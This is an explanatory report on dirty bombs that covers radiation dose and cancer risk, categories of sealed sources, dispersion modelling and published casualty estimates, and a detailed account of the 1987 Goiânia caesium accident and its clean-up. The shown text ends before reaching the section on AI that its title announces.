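# Dirty bombs: how they cause harm, how radioactive sources are protected, and whether AI changes the risk

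## What a dirty bomb is and how radiation harms people

A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The radioactive material adds nothing to the blast, unlike in a nuclear weapon, which draws its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. According to the *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, a fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb. The radioactive cloud from a nuclear explosion could spread over thousands of square miles, while a dirty bomb's would reach a few blocks or a few miles. The NRC expects most dirty bombs to release too little radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, and the explosive to do more bodily harm than the radiation. It therefore calls the dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption".

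Nobody has ever carried out a dirty bomb attack. The US National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021) found no case in the United States or elsewhere. Scribner's *What is a dirty bomb and how dangerous is the weapon* (November 2026) also reported none, following press reports of an Iranian plan against Washington, which Iran denies. What we know about the effects of an attack therefore comes from accidents, experiments and models.

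This report covers how much harm a dirty bomb could do if its radiation killed few people or none, and how well existing controls keep radioactive material from anyone who would try to use it in an attack. It also covers the newer question of whether AI systems make an attack more likely or its consequences worse.

Specialists prefer the broader term radiological dispersal device (RDD) for anything that spreads radioactive material without a nuclear chain reaction, whether by explosives or other means. In practice, people use "RDD" and "dirty bomb" interchangeably. A radiological exposure device (RED) is a radioactive source that someone leaves where it will irradiate people nearby, without spreading the material. Once a trained crew removes the intact source, the place is clean. After a dispersal, crews have to remove radioactive material from the ground, walls and roofs.

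### Radioactivity, exposure and dose

Radioactive atoms are unstable. Each one eventually decays, which means its nucleus changes and gives off radiation as alpha particles, beta particles or gamma rays. Nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, but in any large quantity half the atoms will decay within a fixed time, called the half-life. If the half-life is $T$, the fraction left after a time $t$ is $(1/2)^{t/T}$. Cobalt-60, which is widely used in hospitals and industry, has a half-life of 5.27 years, so about a quarter of it remains after ten and a half years. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30.17 years, so nearly four-fifths of it remains after the same time. Heat, water and chemicals do not change these rates, so cleaning up contamination means moving the material somewhere else or waiting for it to decay.

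Radiation can reach the body from a source outside it or from radioactive material inside it. Spending less time near an external source, staying farther from it, and putting more shielding in between all reduce exposure. For a small source in the open, doubling the distance cuts the dose rate to roughly a quarter. Internal exposure begins when a person inhales or swallows radioactive material, which irradiates nearby tissue until it decays or leaves the body. The route of exposure matters greatly for alpha particles, which cannot get through the outer layer of skin but do considerable damage to living cells beside them.

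Irradiation and contamination are also easy to confuse. Gamma rays that pass through a person do not make them radioactive, just as an X-ray does not make a patient radioactive. Contamination is radioactive material in the wrong place, such as on skin, in hair or in dust on a street. A contaminated person keeps receiving a dose from the material and may pass some of it to other people. The first remedy is to take off outer clothing, which may remove up to 90% of radioactive dust, according to advice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention relayed by Scribner.

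Measuring all this takes three units. The becquerel (Bq) counts decays: one becquerel is one nuclear decay per second, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion of them. It describes the material and gives no direct measure of harm, because a very active source behind thick shielding may give the people around it almost no dose. The gray (Gy) measures what the body takes in, as one joule of radiation energy per kilogram of tissue. The sievert (Sv) adjusts that energy for the harm it does, in two steps that ICRP, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, defines in its 2007 recommendations. The first step multiplies the absorbed dose $D$ in each tissue by a factor $w_R$ for the type of radiation. The second multiplies the result by a factor $w_T$ for that tissue's share of the overall harm, and adds up the tissues:

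$$E = \sum_T w_T \sum_R w_R \, D_{T,R}$$

The sum $E$ is the effective dose. $w_R$ is 1 for gamma rays and beta particles, so one gray of gamma rays to the whole body gives an effective dose of one sievert. For alpha particles, $w_R$ is 20. American documents often use an older unit, the rem. One sievert equals 100 rem.

A sievert is a very large dose, so most everyday doses are given in thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv). People in the United Kingdom receive an average of 2.3 mSv a year from natural background radiation, and a CT scan of the spine gives about 10 mSv, according to *Oxford review*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope about work by a team under Angela McLean. American rules allow a radiation worker 50 mSv a year. Natural sources still account for most of the world population's dose, according to ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global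 radiation report* (2026), which presents a new United Nations assessment.

### Illness above a threshold dose

Radiation harms health in two main ways, and they follow different rules.

The first is damage to tissue. High doses kill cells or stop them from working. A tissue can lose some cells without visible effect, so injury appears only when the losses pass a critical level, and higher doses then make it worse. Examples are skin burns and acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a large dose to the whole body in a short time. The syndrome typically starts with nausea and vomiting. In serious cases the bone marrow then fails to replace blood cells, which leaves the patient vulnerable to infection and bleeding.

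Because people differ in their sensitivity to radiation, ICRP by convention sets the threshold at the dose that produces the effect in about 1% of those exposed. ICRP judges that absorbed doses up to around 100 milligrays do not impair any tissue enough for a doctor to notice, whether the dose comes all at once or is repeated every year. Acute radiation syndrome requires a dose several times higher. Someone who receives 20 mSv from contaminated ground, twice the dose of that spine scan, will not fall ill from it in the following days or weeks.

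The distinction is less clear for some tissues. The commission has put the threshold for the lens of the eye at 0.5 Gy, but some research now suggests that cataracts may have a lower threshold or none.

### Cancer risk at lower doses

The second kind of harm is cancer. Radiation can alter a cell's DNA without killing the cell, and years later that cell may grow into a tumour. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. Radiation specialists call such effects stochastic, meaning that they occur at random among the people exposed.

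For radiation protection, nearly every regulator uses the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that the added risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. The usual coefficient is 5% per sievert, which ICRP recommends as an approximate risk of fatal cancer across a whole population. (Its more detailed estimate, which also gives weight to cancers that patients survive, is 5.5%, or 4.1% for adult workers.) At 5% per sievert, a dose of 10 mSv adds 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000, and 100 mSv adds 0.5%, or one in 200. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so a dose of 100 mSv would raise a person's risk from about 20% to 20.5%.

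McLean's team gives a higher estimate for the same dose. If 100 people each briefly received 100 mSv, on average one would develop cancer because of it and 42 would develop cancer from other causes, AuntMinnieEurope reports. The estimate is higher partly because it is for cancers, while the 5% is for deaths. It may also be higher because ICRP halves the risk in its coefficient to allow for doses that are small or arrive slowly, since the evidence comes largely from people who received high doses very quickly. ICRP calls this factor of two a broad judgement, and a US panel that reviewed much of the same evidence settled on 1.5.

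The main evidence for the straight line between dose and cancer risk is the long follow-up of survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, which covered 47 years of cancer deaths by the time of the 2007 recommendations. Among the survivors, solid cancers rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligrays. Below that, the expected effect is so small compared with the ordinary cancer rate that differences in smoking, diet or general health can hide or mimic it. The NRC describes this as a signal-to-noise problem.

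that is a fair description, since a larger study shrinks the noise only slowly.

Studies of nuclear workers help show the effects of doses that build up over years. The International Nuclear Workers Study follows French, British and American staff. Its latest update found that deaths from solid cancer rise with cumulative dose even at the low dose rates of ordinary work, according to the 2025 review *Low-Dose Ionizing Radiation and Thyroid Diseases and Functional Modifications in Exposed Workers*. This is evidence against the idea that slow exposure is harmless. But cells repair damaged DNA, and the French academies argued in 2005 for a practical threshold below which radiation causes no cancer.

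The dispute has become political in the United States. In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to reconsider the model. In the rule it proposed in July 2026, the NRC kept the linear model as the most appropriate one available. It found no scientific consensus on any threshold and cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be at most 10 mSv. But it proposed dropping the requirement that licensees keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", saying that companies and inspectors had come to read this as "as low as possible". Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical basis for the change.

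This argument matters for dirty bombs because an attack could give small doses to a great many people. If a million people each received 1 mSv, multiplying by 5% per sievert would give 50 deaths, an alarming figure that no study could confirm or rule out. The linear model is a cautious basis for setting dose limits, but it is poorly suited to estimating casualties. ICRP advises against using such calculations in public health planning when very small doses reach large populations over long periods.

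### Sealed sources and the five categories

Most of the radioactive material that worries security planners is in machines used in medicine and industry. Hospitals use it to treat cancer and irradiate blood for transfusion, manufacturers to sterilise medical devices, and inspectors to look for flaws in welds. In most of these machines the material is a sealed source, which means it is enclosed in a capsule, usually two layers of stainless steel, that looks like a small, ordinary piece of metal. An intact capsule can expose people to radiation only from outside the body. If it breaks, people can also inhale or swallow the material, as they did at Goiânia in Brazil in 1987.

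The United States alone has about 80,000 radioactive sources in the two most dangerous categories, according to the National Academies. The categories come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, which set them out in *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005). Some substances are more dangerous than others at the same activity, so the agency divides each source's activity by a danger value for its substance and uses the ratio to assign a category. The descriptions below follow the NRC's *Categories of radiation sources* and assume that nobody is managing the source safely.

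| Category | Danger to a person close to the unshielded source | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent injury likely after more than a few minutes; death probable after a few minutes to an hour | Irradiators, radiotherapy machines |
| 2 | Permanent injury possible within minutes to hours; death possible after hours to days | Industrial radiography |
| 3 | Permanent injury possible within hours; death possible but unlikely after days to weeks | Fixed industrial gauges |
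| 4 | Temporary injury possible but unlikely, after many weeks | Portable gauges, low-dose implants for cancer treatment |
| 5 | No permanent injury | X-ray fluorescence devices |

The ranking covers only harm that occurs above a threshold dose. The IAEA left out later cancers, reasoning that a source in a higher category will generally carry a higher cancer risk too. The National Academies point out that this overlooks people who were never close to the source but still received a low dose. The ranking also leaves out economic and social damage, which there was no accepted way to measure when the IAEA drew up the system. IAEA staff said in 2020 that they had no plans to revise it.

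Philipp Bleek, who studies weapons proliferation at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, sees an "inverse relationship" between how feasible a radiological weapon is and how consequential it would be (O'Connor, 2026, *What Iran Needs to Build a 'Dirty Bomb' and Use It*). Intensely radioactive material endangers a thief as well as bystanders, and it is hard to obtain, move and work with. Material that is easier to get tends to be weaker. The relationship is an expert's rule of thumb that nobody has measured. It probably holds better for deaths than for economic damage, because contamination far too weak to make anyone ill can still empty a neighbourhood.

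## Why spreading radioactive material causes few radiation deaths

A strong radioactive source can kill someone who stays beside it for an hour. If an explosion scatters the same material over streets and roofs, each person receives radiation mainly from the small fraction that lies nearby. According to the NRC, radioactive material becomes less concentrated and less harmful as it spreads.

The arithmetic is easiest for a substance that emits gamma rays and lies evenly on flat ground. If the total activity is $A$ and the contaminated area is $S$, each square metre holds $A/S$. The dose rate to a person standing there is roughly

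$$\dot{D} = k\,\frac{A}{S}$$

where $k$ depends on the substance. If the same activity covers a hundred times the area, the dose rate falls to a hundredth. Real contamination is patchy, because wind, rain and walls leave more of it in some places than in others, so the formula gives only an average.

Spreading the material over a larger area also exposes more people. With $\rho$ residents per square metre, $\rho S$ people each receive a dose proportional to $A/S$, and the area cancels out. If nobody leaves, the sum of everyone's doses is therefore about the same however widely the material spreads, and so is the number of later cancer deaths that the linear no-threshold model predicts. But acute radiation syndrome occurs only above a threshold dose, so dilution can prevent it entirely by keeping everyone below that threshold.

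Exposure time matters as much as dilution, because a person's dose is the dose rate multiplied by the hours they are exposed. Weak contamination takes a long time to deliver a dangerous dose, so people have time to go indoors, take off dusty clothes, wash and move away.

### The blast, the cloud and the ground

In the first seconds, the explosion is the main danger. *Radiological Dispersal Device (RDD)*, a public advice page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says that only people very close to the blast would receive enough radiation to make them seriously ill immediately. The explosion is also most likely to kill or injure those people. A medical review, *Management of Casualties from Radiation Events*, says acute radiation syndrome is highly unlikely, but tells medical teams to check wounds for radioactive fragments, which would keep irradiating the surrounding tissue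 until a surgeon removed them.

Over the following minutes, dust and smoke drift downwind. Breathing is now the main route of exposure for most people, since contaminated air surrounds them and some of what they inhale stays in the lungs. Their intake depends on the concentration in the air, how fast they breathe and how long the cloud takes to pass. The cloud thins as it widens, and the wind soon carries it off. Going indoors and shutting the windows reduces intake, whereas someone who flees at once may travel with the cloud, so emergency plans generally call for people near an outdoor explosion to shelter first. Under the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Planning Guidance for Responding to and Recovering from Radiological Dispersal Device (RDD)* (2023), authorities then evacuate contaminated areas in phases over the next few days.

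After the cloud has gone, the ground takes over. Gamma rays from material on streets, soil and roofs become the largest source of dose, and can remain so for years. Stepping a few metres to one side, which helps a great deal near a small source, does little here because the next patch of ground is contaminated too. A person has to leave the area or put a building in between. Dust that wind and traffic stir up adds some internal dose, and so can contaminated food and water, though authorities can restrict those. (For a substance that emits mainly alpha particles, the ground gives almost no external dose, and the dust remains the chief concern.)

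In 2019, a contractor removing a caesium source from a research building in Seattle accidentally released a small part of the caesium. The National Academies' *Managing the Risks and Benefits of Radioactive Sources* (2024) reports that 13 workers and observers received doses of at most 0.55 mSv, about what a person in the United Kingdom receives from natural background radiation in three months. More than 200 researchers and laboratory staff nevertheless had to move out. The accident shows that a release can displace many people even when the doses are small, but it involved no explosion and little material, so it can't show how large the doses from an attack would be.

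### A year on contaminated ground

Suppose a survey team measures 2.3 microsieverts an hour in a residential street. (A microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert.) A year has 8,760 hours, so a person who never left the street would receive

$$2.3 \times 8{,}760 \approx 20{,}000 \text{ microsieverts} = 20 \text{ mSv}$$

At 5% per sievert, this dose adds about 0.1 percentage points to the person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer. If 10,000 people spent the year there, the linear model would predict ten extra deaths over decades, on top of roughly 2,000 deaths from solid cancers that would have happened anyway. The dose is less than half the annual US limit for radiation workers.

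Real residents would receive less because they spend much of the day indoors. Someone who spends eight hours a day outside and 16 in a house whose walls cut the dose rate to 40% of the outdoor level would receive about 12 mSv.

Nobody in the street would develop acute radiation syndrome, because the dose would build up far too slowly. At a steady 2.3 microsieverts an hour, a person would take about 50 years to receive one sievert. If the contamination were caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years, decay alone would keep the total below 0.9 sieverts however long the person stayed. Even at a hundred times the initial rate, one sievert would take six months to build up, so people would have ample time to leave.

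Authorities might still close the street. American guidelines recommend relocation when the projected first-year dose reaches 20 millisieverts (mSv), according to *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That threshold is defensible because the risk to residents grows over years. Someone who stayed on the caesium-contaminated street constantly for fifty years would receive about 600 mSv and have an added cancer risk of around 3%, which most people would refuse if they had a choice.

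### People whom dilution does not protect

All of this assumes that the material has spread out and that people know about it. An unbroken strong source can give someone close to it a fatal dose from outside the body, which is also the danger of an exposure device. If a source breaks into a few large pieces, each piece may still be dangerous to a person who picks it up.

Dilution also fails to protect people who swallow the material, because they carry a concentrated amount inside the body. Four people died after the 1987 accident at Goiânia, which involved no explosive. GAO attributes the very high contamination there to people rubbing the caesium on their skin and eating with contaminated hands. Few people would do that with dust from a bombing if they had been told what it was.

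Limiting the harm therefore depends largely on recognising the radioactive material early. An explosion brings fire crews and police, and the NRC notes that many emergency responders already carry equipment that readily detects radiation. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) expects responders to identify a dispersal by explosives fairly quickly, in time to limit the harm to health. If nobody realises that radioactive material is present, people won't know to wash, shelter or leave, and small daily doses will keep adding up. The report does not rule out some deaths even when responders recognise the dispersal. The number would depend on the explosion, the material and how close people were.

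### How planners estimate the consequences

Emergency planners can't test a dirty bomb on a city, so they rely on computer models. A model requires data on what material was released, how much, where and when. It also requires data on the weather, especially the wind, and some representation of the buildings, which channel air along streets and trap it in courtyards. Estimating casualties from the contamination also requires data on how many people are in each place at that hour and how many of them are indoors.

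The model calculates how air moves through the area and how the wind carries and dilutes the released material. From this it estimates how much people breathe in and how much settles on each patch of ground, and converts both into doses. The resulting map outlines the places where the projected dose exceeds a guideline. Planners use it to decide who should shelter, who should leave and where crews should measure first.

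Much of this work happens before any emergency. *Dispersion and ground deposition of radioactive material according to airflow patterns* describes a method that uses five years of past weather to show planners which areas a release from a given place would usually affect. It also notes that experts have not agreed on a reference model for such decisions, partly because all the models are so uncertain.

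In the first minutes, responders use fixed distances rather than wait for a model. RadResponder's *Perimeter & Zones*, a reference page for emergency crews, lists the distances to use before anyone has taken measurements. After an outdoor explosion, the hot zone, where crews control entry, extends 250 metres in all directions. People shelter indoors within 500 metres, and within 2,000 metres in the direction of the contamination. Crews then redraw the zones as readings come in. The distances come from *Radiological Dispersal Device (RDD) Response Guidance* (2017), by the National Urban Security Technology Laboratory, a US federal laboratory that supports first responders.

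### How accurate the models are

The most relevant test used measurements from Oklahoma City, where in 2003 scientists released puffs of a harmless gas downtown and tracked them with fast sensors. The European Commission's research centre later organised a comparison of nine dispersion models against these data, with dirty bombs in mind. *UDINEE* (Hernández-Ceballos, Hanna and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for eight of the puffs. The modelling groups knew the place, time and amount of each release, and had wind measurements and the position and height of the buildings.

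Even so, the models did poorly on concentrations. The usual score is the share of predictions that fall between half and double the measured value. No model scored above 36% for the concentration from moment to moment, or above 40% for the concentration added up over the passage of the puff. The added-up concentration matters more for health because it determines how much a person breathes in.

Whether that counts as failure depends on the standard. In *The 2016 Al-Mishraq sulphur plant fire* (2016), a study of smoke from a fire in Iraq, a result is good if half the predictions fall within a factor of two of the measured values. For cities, specialists accept 30%, according to *Atmospheric boundary layer over urban roughness* (2025). The best models in Oklahoma City met the urban standard but would have failed the general standard of half. The urban standard is lower because cities are harder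 to model, but that doesn't make the maps more reliable for the people who use them.

The models were better at predicting where the gas went than how concentrated it was. In *Preface*, the introduction to the project's papers, Galmarini, Hanna and colleagues (2019) judge that several systems could reliably locate the puffs and show how far they extended, but that the predicted concentrations were much less certain and varied widely from model to model. Scores for peak concentration ranged from 10% to 60%, and scores for a puff's arrival time ranged from 0% to 100%.

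Some of this disagreement comes from how the models are built. Six of the nine simulate airflow around individual buildings, using grid cells a few metres across, while the other three treat the city more or less as a rough surface. The choice of wind data matters too. One group ran the same model with two wind settings, and the results differed by about as much as models typically differ from measurements. Letting the wind vary during the simulation, as it does in reality, improved the predictions.

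Better software would not remove all the error. Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues show three puffs that produced markedly different readings at the same sensor, during one session and in similar weather. Turbulence carries each puff along a different path. A model predicts the average of many such releases, and the single release in a real emergency may be far from that average.

The spread of material in a real attack would probably be harder to predict than in the trial, which involved no explosion and used a gas that did not settle on the ground as radioactive dust does. Responders also would not know at first how much material had escaped. Predictions for the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident give some idea of the possible errors, though over far greater distances. Mészáros, Leelőssy and colleagues (2016), in *Predictability of the dispersion of Fukushima-derived radionuclides*, compared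 a global model with readings from 182 monitoring stations and found that it typically predicted peak concentrations to within about a factor of ten.

The National Urban Security Technology Laboratory's *Radiological Dispersal Device (RDD) Immediate Response Guidance (2nd Edition)* (2025) states that research can "confidently estimate the realistic consequences" of an outdoor explosion. This may be fair for the broad picture, since models are good enough to support the claim that few people would die of radiation. They are much less reliable for estimating how many people would lose their homes. If the projected dose at an address is 20 mSv and the model is wrong by a factor of two, the true dose is 10 or 40 mSv. Nobody would fall ill at either dose, but the error could put the address on the wrong side of the relocation line.

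### Published casualty estimates

The most detailed public figures come from two studies by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Both modelled a dirty bomb in New York City, one with a larger radioactive source than the other. GAO published the main results.

| Estimate | Larger source | Smaller source |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 |
| People evacuated | about 195,000 | about 102,000 |
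| Deaths caused by the evacuation | about 1,500 | about 800 |
| People relocated for longer | about 14,000 | about 12,000 |

The zeros in the table cover only deaths from acute radiation effects within a few months of exposure. They exclude later cancers and deaths from the explosion itself. Within those limits, other assessments agree. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the Department of Homeland Security office responsible for such weapons considers direct radiation casualties unlikely from sources in categories 1, 2 and 3. According to *Radiation emergency preparedness in the middle east*, a review of preparedness in the Gulf region, acute exposure would be modest in most realistic cases.

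The estimate of evacuation deaths is much less certain. Sandia based it on Fukushima, where, as one expert told GAO, radiation killed few people and the evacuation killed many. Sandia meant deaths among frail people who do not survive being moved, not deaths in traffic accidents on the way out. In both scenarios the estimate works out to about one death for every 130 people evacuated, so its accuracy depends on how well Fukushima predicts what would happen in New York. Many people from Fukushima stayed away for years, while roughly nine in ten evacuees in Sandia's scenarios would not need longer-term relocation, which suggests the estimate is too high. On the other hand, another of GAO's experts expected many people outside the official zone to leave as well, which would raise the number of deaths. Sandia did not calculate a range of uncertainty for either scenario.

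NRC staff reject the GAO report that relied on these figures. Their *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit* says the report makes faulty assumptions about the risk and consequences of an attack, and ignores what federal, state and local agencies could do to limit the damage. Neither side expects radiation to kill many people quickly. They disagree about evacuation deaths and economic losses, and about whether these should affect security rules.

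If Sandia's rate is roughly right, leaving can be more dangerous than staying. One death per 130 evacuees is a risk of nearly 0.8%, about eight times the 0.1% that the linear model gives for a year on the street at 2.3 microsieverts an hour. The comparison is crude because the evacuation deaths would come within months or a few years, mostly among the old and the sick, while the cancers would come decades later and more among the young. But for a nursing home on that street, a hurried evacuation would almost certainly be more dangerous than staying.

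## The Goiânia accident of 1987

The best-documented case of radioactive material spreading through a city is an accident in Goiânia, a Brazilian state capital of about a million people. In September 1987, two men looking for scrap metal took a radioactive source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic. It contained 50.9 TBq of caesium-137 as caesium chloride, a salt that dissolves easily in water. The capsule broke, and for about two weeks families and neighbours handled the material without knowing what it was. Four people died and 28 had radiation burns. Officials screened about 112,000 people and found 249 with caesium on their skin or inside their bodies. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) reconstructs these events from information that Brazilian experts provided.

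### From the clinic to the scrapyard

The clinic had two treatment machines, one with a cobalt source and one with the caesium source. When the clinic moved, around the end of 1985, it took the cobalt machine and left the caesium machine behind, amid a dispute over who owned the building's contents. Its licence made a physicist and a physician jointly responsible for reporting such changes to Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN), but CNEN received no proper notice. Most of the old clinic was soon demolished, and the treatment rooms were left derelict. CNEN had licensed the source, but state health departments were responsible for inspecting clinics, and some did so more thoroughly than others.

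The two men took the part that held the source home in a wheelbarrow. By 13 September both were vomiting, and they blamed something they had eaten. One saw a doctor, who diagnosed an allergic reaction to bad food. The capsule had broken by the time they sold the pieces to a scrap dealer on 18 September. That night the dealer noticed a blue glow. He thought the powder might be valuable or supernatural, and took it into his house. Friends and relatives came to look, and several went home with fragments the size of rice grains. Some rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter.

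Doctors repeatedly missed the cause. They gave the dealer's wife, Maria Gabriela, the same diagnosis of a food allergy when she went to hospital with vomiting and diarrhoea, and they mistook other patients' burns for a skin disease. By 28 September, Maria Gabriela was convinced that the powder was making people ill. That day she and one of her husband's employees took the remnants by bus to the city's public health department, where she told a doctor that it was "killing her family".

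Another doctor, at the city's tropical diseases hospital, had begun to suspect radiation. The next morning a medical physicist who happened to be visiting Goiânia borrowed a radiation meter from an office that prospected for uranium. While he was still some distance from the health department, the meter went to the top of its scale whichever way he pointed it. He assumed it was broken and went back for another. He reached the health department just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

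The discovery therefore owed much to chance and to the persistence of a woman who was already dying. The IAEA concluded that no system of inspection can replace the licence holder's responsibility for a source. It also suggested warning marks that ordinary people would recognise. According to *Goiania's Legacy*, a retrospective from the International Radiation Protection Association, rules for medical and industrial sources had been weak worldwide before 1987. The IAEA then introduced stricter safety standards, and regulators began to consider replacing caesium chloride.

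### How the four people died

The dead were Maria Gabriela, her six-year-old niece Leide and two young men who worked at the scrapyard. The table compares their estimated doses with those of four survivors.

| Person | Main exposure | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leide, 6 | Handled fragments while eating | 6.0 Gy | Died |
| Maria Gabriela, 38 | Kept the material at home for days | 5.7 Gy | Died |
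| Scrapyard worker, 18 | Worked on the remnants | 5.3 Gy | Died |
| Scrapyard worker, 22 | Worked on the remnants | 4.5 Gy | Died |
| The scrap dealer | Kept the material at home, but was out more | 7.0 Gy | Survived |
| Maria Gabriela's mother | Nursed her for two days | 4.3 Gy | Survived |
| Employee on the bus | Carried the bag on his shoulder | 3.0 Gy | Survived |
| Health department doctor | Had the bag on his desk | 1.3 Gy | Survived |

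Leide's father had brought fragments home and put them on the table during a meal. She ate with her hands and swallowed more caesium than anyone else whose intake doctors measured. By the time she died, the caesium in her body had delivered a dose of about 4 Gy. The two workers probably received most of their dose from outside the body, over a few days beside material that had almost no shielding left.

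The dealer had the highest dose in the table and survived. The IAEA suggests this was because he spent more time out of the house, so he received his dose in separate exposures and his body could repair some of the damage in between. Maria Gabriela's mother took in a hundredth as much caesium as Leide, so nearly all of her 4.3 Gy must have come from caesium outside her body. The doctor's intake was negligible because the material stayed in its bag, but standing near it still gave him 1.3 Gy.

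These estimates come from blood samples. Radiation breaks chromosomes in white blood cells, and the cells sometimes rejoin the pieces wrongly. A laboratory in Rio de Janeiro counted these abnormal chromosomes and compared the counts with those from blood exposed to known doses. It had no reference curve for caesium-137, so it used one for cobalt-60. Laboratories abroad estimated lower doses from the same patients' blood. The ranking of patients by dose is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

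The laboratory tested 110 people whom doctors thought might have received more than 0.1 Gy. Twenty-one had estimated doses above 1 Gy, including eight above 4 Gy. The four people who died were among those eight. Most of the 249 contaminated people therefore received far less than a fatal dose. Of the 249, 120 had caesium only on their skin or clothes, where crews could easily clean it off. The other 129 also had caesium inside their bodies.

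### Screening and treatment

On the evening of 29 September, the authorities turned the city's Olympic stadium into a screening centre. Goiânia had no plan for a radiological emergency on this scale. Doctors and physicists used contamination readings, symptoms and family connections to identify 22 people who might have received high doses, and put them in separate tents. Nobody had yet washed them, because officials feared contaminating the water. When specialists from CNEN arrived that night, they sent everyone who was contaminated to the showers. Among the 22, repeated washing with soap and water removed 50–80% of the caesium on the skin.

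By then 11 other patients were in local hospitals, and doctors moved them to a single ward at the city's general hospital. The staff there had no training in treating contaminated patients and left them unattended until the specialists came. A strike made matters worse, and other doctors in the city were reluctant to help. The danger to medical staff turned out to be small. Over three months of care, none of them received as much as 5 mSv, a tenth of the annual limit for radiation workers.

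Twenty people needed hospital treatment, 14 of them at a naval hospital in Rio de Janeiro with a ward for radiation casualties. Doctors isolated the patients and gave them antibiotics and transfusions of platelets, which help blood clot, to guard against the infections and bleeding of acute radiation syndrome. The four who died had internal bleeding and infections. One survivor needed an amputation.

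Doctors also had to get the caesium out of people's bodies. An adult normally loses half of it in about 100 days, mostly through urine. Prussian blue, a pigment taken by mouth, binds caesium in the gut and carries it out in the faeces. The IAEA's report gives the number of people treated with it as 46 in one chapter and 62 in another. In some patients, the drug caused four times as much caesium to leave in faeces as in urine. The evidence that it speeds removal is good, since doctors could compare excretion with and without it in the same person, but it is much harder to say how much later harm it prevented.

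The doctors had less success with GM-CSF, then a new drug for stimulating the bone marrow. Eight patients received it and four died, while two patients exposed to very high doses of radiation recovered without it. Eight patients are far too few to show whether the drug helped, and the IAEA thought the doctors might have given it in the wrong dose or at the wrong time.

*Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* lists Goiânia as one of the three most relevant cases of accidental caesium intake. In the other two, Semipalatinsk and the Techa River, people also received other kinds of radiation exposure, which makes the effect of the caesium harder to isolate.

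### Cleaning up the city

Monitoring teams found seven heavily contaminated places, mainly scrapyards and homes within about one square kilometre. A helicopter surveyed 67 square kilometres of the city in two days, and cars with detectors covered more than 2,000 kilometres of road. The teams also asked patients where they had been and who had visited them, which led to 42 less contaminated sites. Some were outside the city, because people had carried caesium away on their clothes and belongings. Teams checked banknotes too, largely to reassure the public.

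The physicist who discovered the accident had to decide on the spot which homes to empty. He chose a limit of 2.5 microsieverts an hour. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, that gives

$$2.5 \times 2{,}000 = 5{,}000 \text{ microsieverts} = 5 \text{ mSv}$$

which had been the annual dose limit for members of the public. People spend more hours at home than at work, but CNEN expected to finish the clean-up in about three months and judged that the two differences roughly cancelled out. After about a week it relaxed the limit for houses to 10 microsieverts an hour, still aiming to keep the year's dose under 5 mSv. International guidance at the time did not normally call for evacuation below 50 mSv a year.

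The authorities evacuated 200 people from 41 houses, 30 of which were fit to live in again within two weeks. Crews cleaned 42 houses with vacuum cleaners and water jets, and demolished seven others because they were so contaminated. They dug up topsoil from yards and gardens and covered the ground with concrete or clean soil. They also cleaned 45 public places, including pavements, squares and bars, and found caesium on about 50 vehicles. CNEN had expected rain to wash the caesium away, but the ground dried in the heat and the wind blew contaminated dust onto roofs. This dust became the main source of radiation inside some houses.

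Residents had to watch crews pile up their toys and photographs for possible disposal. The crews tried to save things of sentimental value, but seeing the piles upset residents and technicians.

The IAEA's short summary of the accident, *Radiation sources*, reports that more than 700 people took part in the response and that the workers' average dose was about 20% of the annual limit. The slowest part was the political decision about where to put the waste. Nobody wanted it, and officials ruled out every site within Goiânia before choosing one 20 kilometres away, on the understanding that it would be temporary. Major demolition could not start until mid-November, seven weeks after the discovery. Crews then worked 12-hour shifts every day, often in heavy rain, to finish the worst sites before Christmas, and completed the rest in March 1988.

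A handful of caesium chloride had produced about 3,500 cubic metres of waste, or more than 275 lorry loads. The IAEA attributes this volume directly to the strict limits, which CNEN adopted under strong political and public pressure. It argues that the limits suited normal conditions better than the aftermath of an accident. This criticism seems harsh for the first evacuations, because the physicist had no quick way to measure what people had swallowed or inhaled. It is stronger for the later clean-up, when the main danger had passed and there was time to weigh the cost of removing soil against the radiation dose this would prevent.

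Crews recovered an estimated 44 TBq of caesium, about 7 TBq less than the source had contained. The estimate was rough enough that measurement error could account for the whole difference, though newspapers reported that the 7 TBq might still be loose in the city. Surveys of streets, soil and water were a better guide to safety than the estimate. The waste is now in a near-surface repository on the outskirts of Goiânia. According to IRPA, it must stay isolated for 300 years. That is about ten half-lives of caesium-137, after which about a thousandth of the caesium will remain.

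### Stigma, lost trade and compensation

Most of the people who came for screening had had no contact with the caesium, and about one in 450 was contaminated. In a CNEN survey, 74% of those screened had come voluntarily because they were afraid of radiation. The Chernobyl disaster had happened the year before, and many people in Goiânia feared incurable disease.

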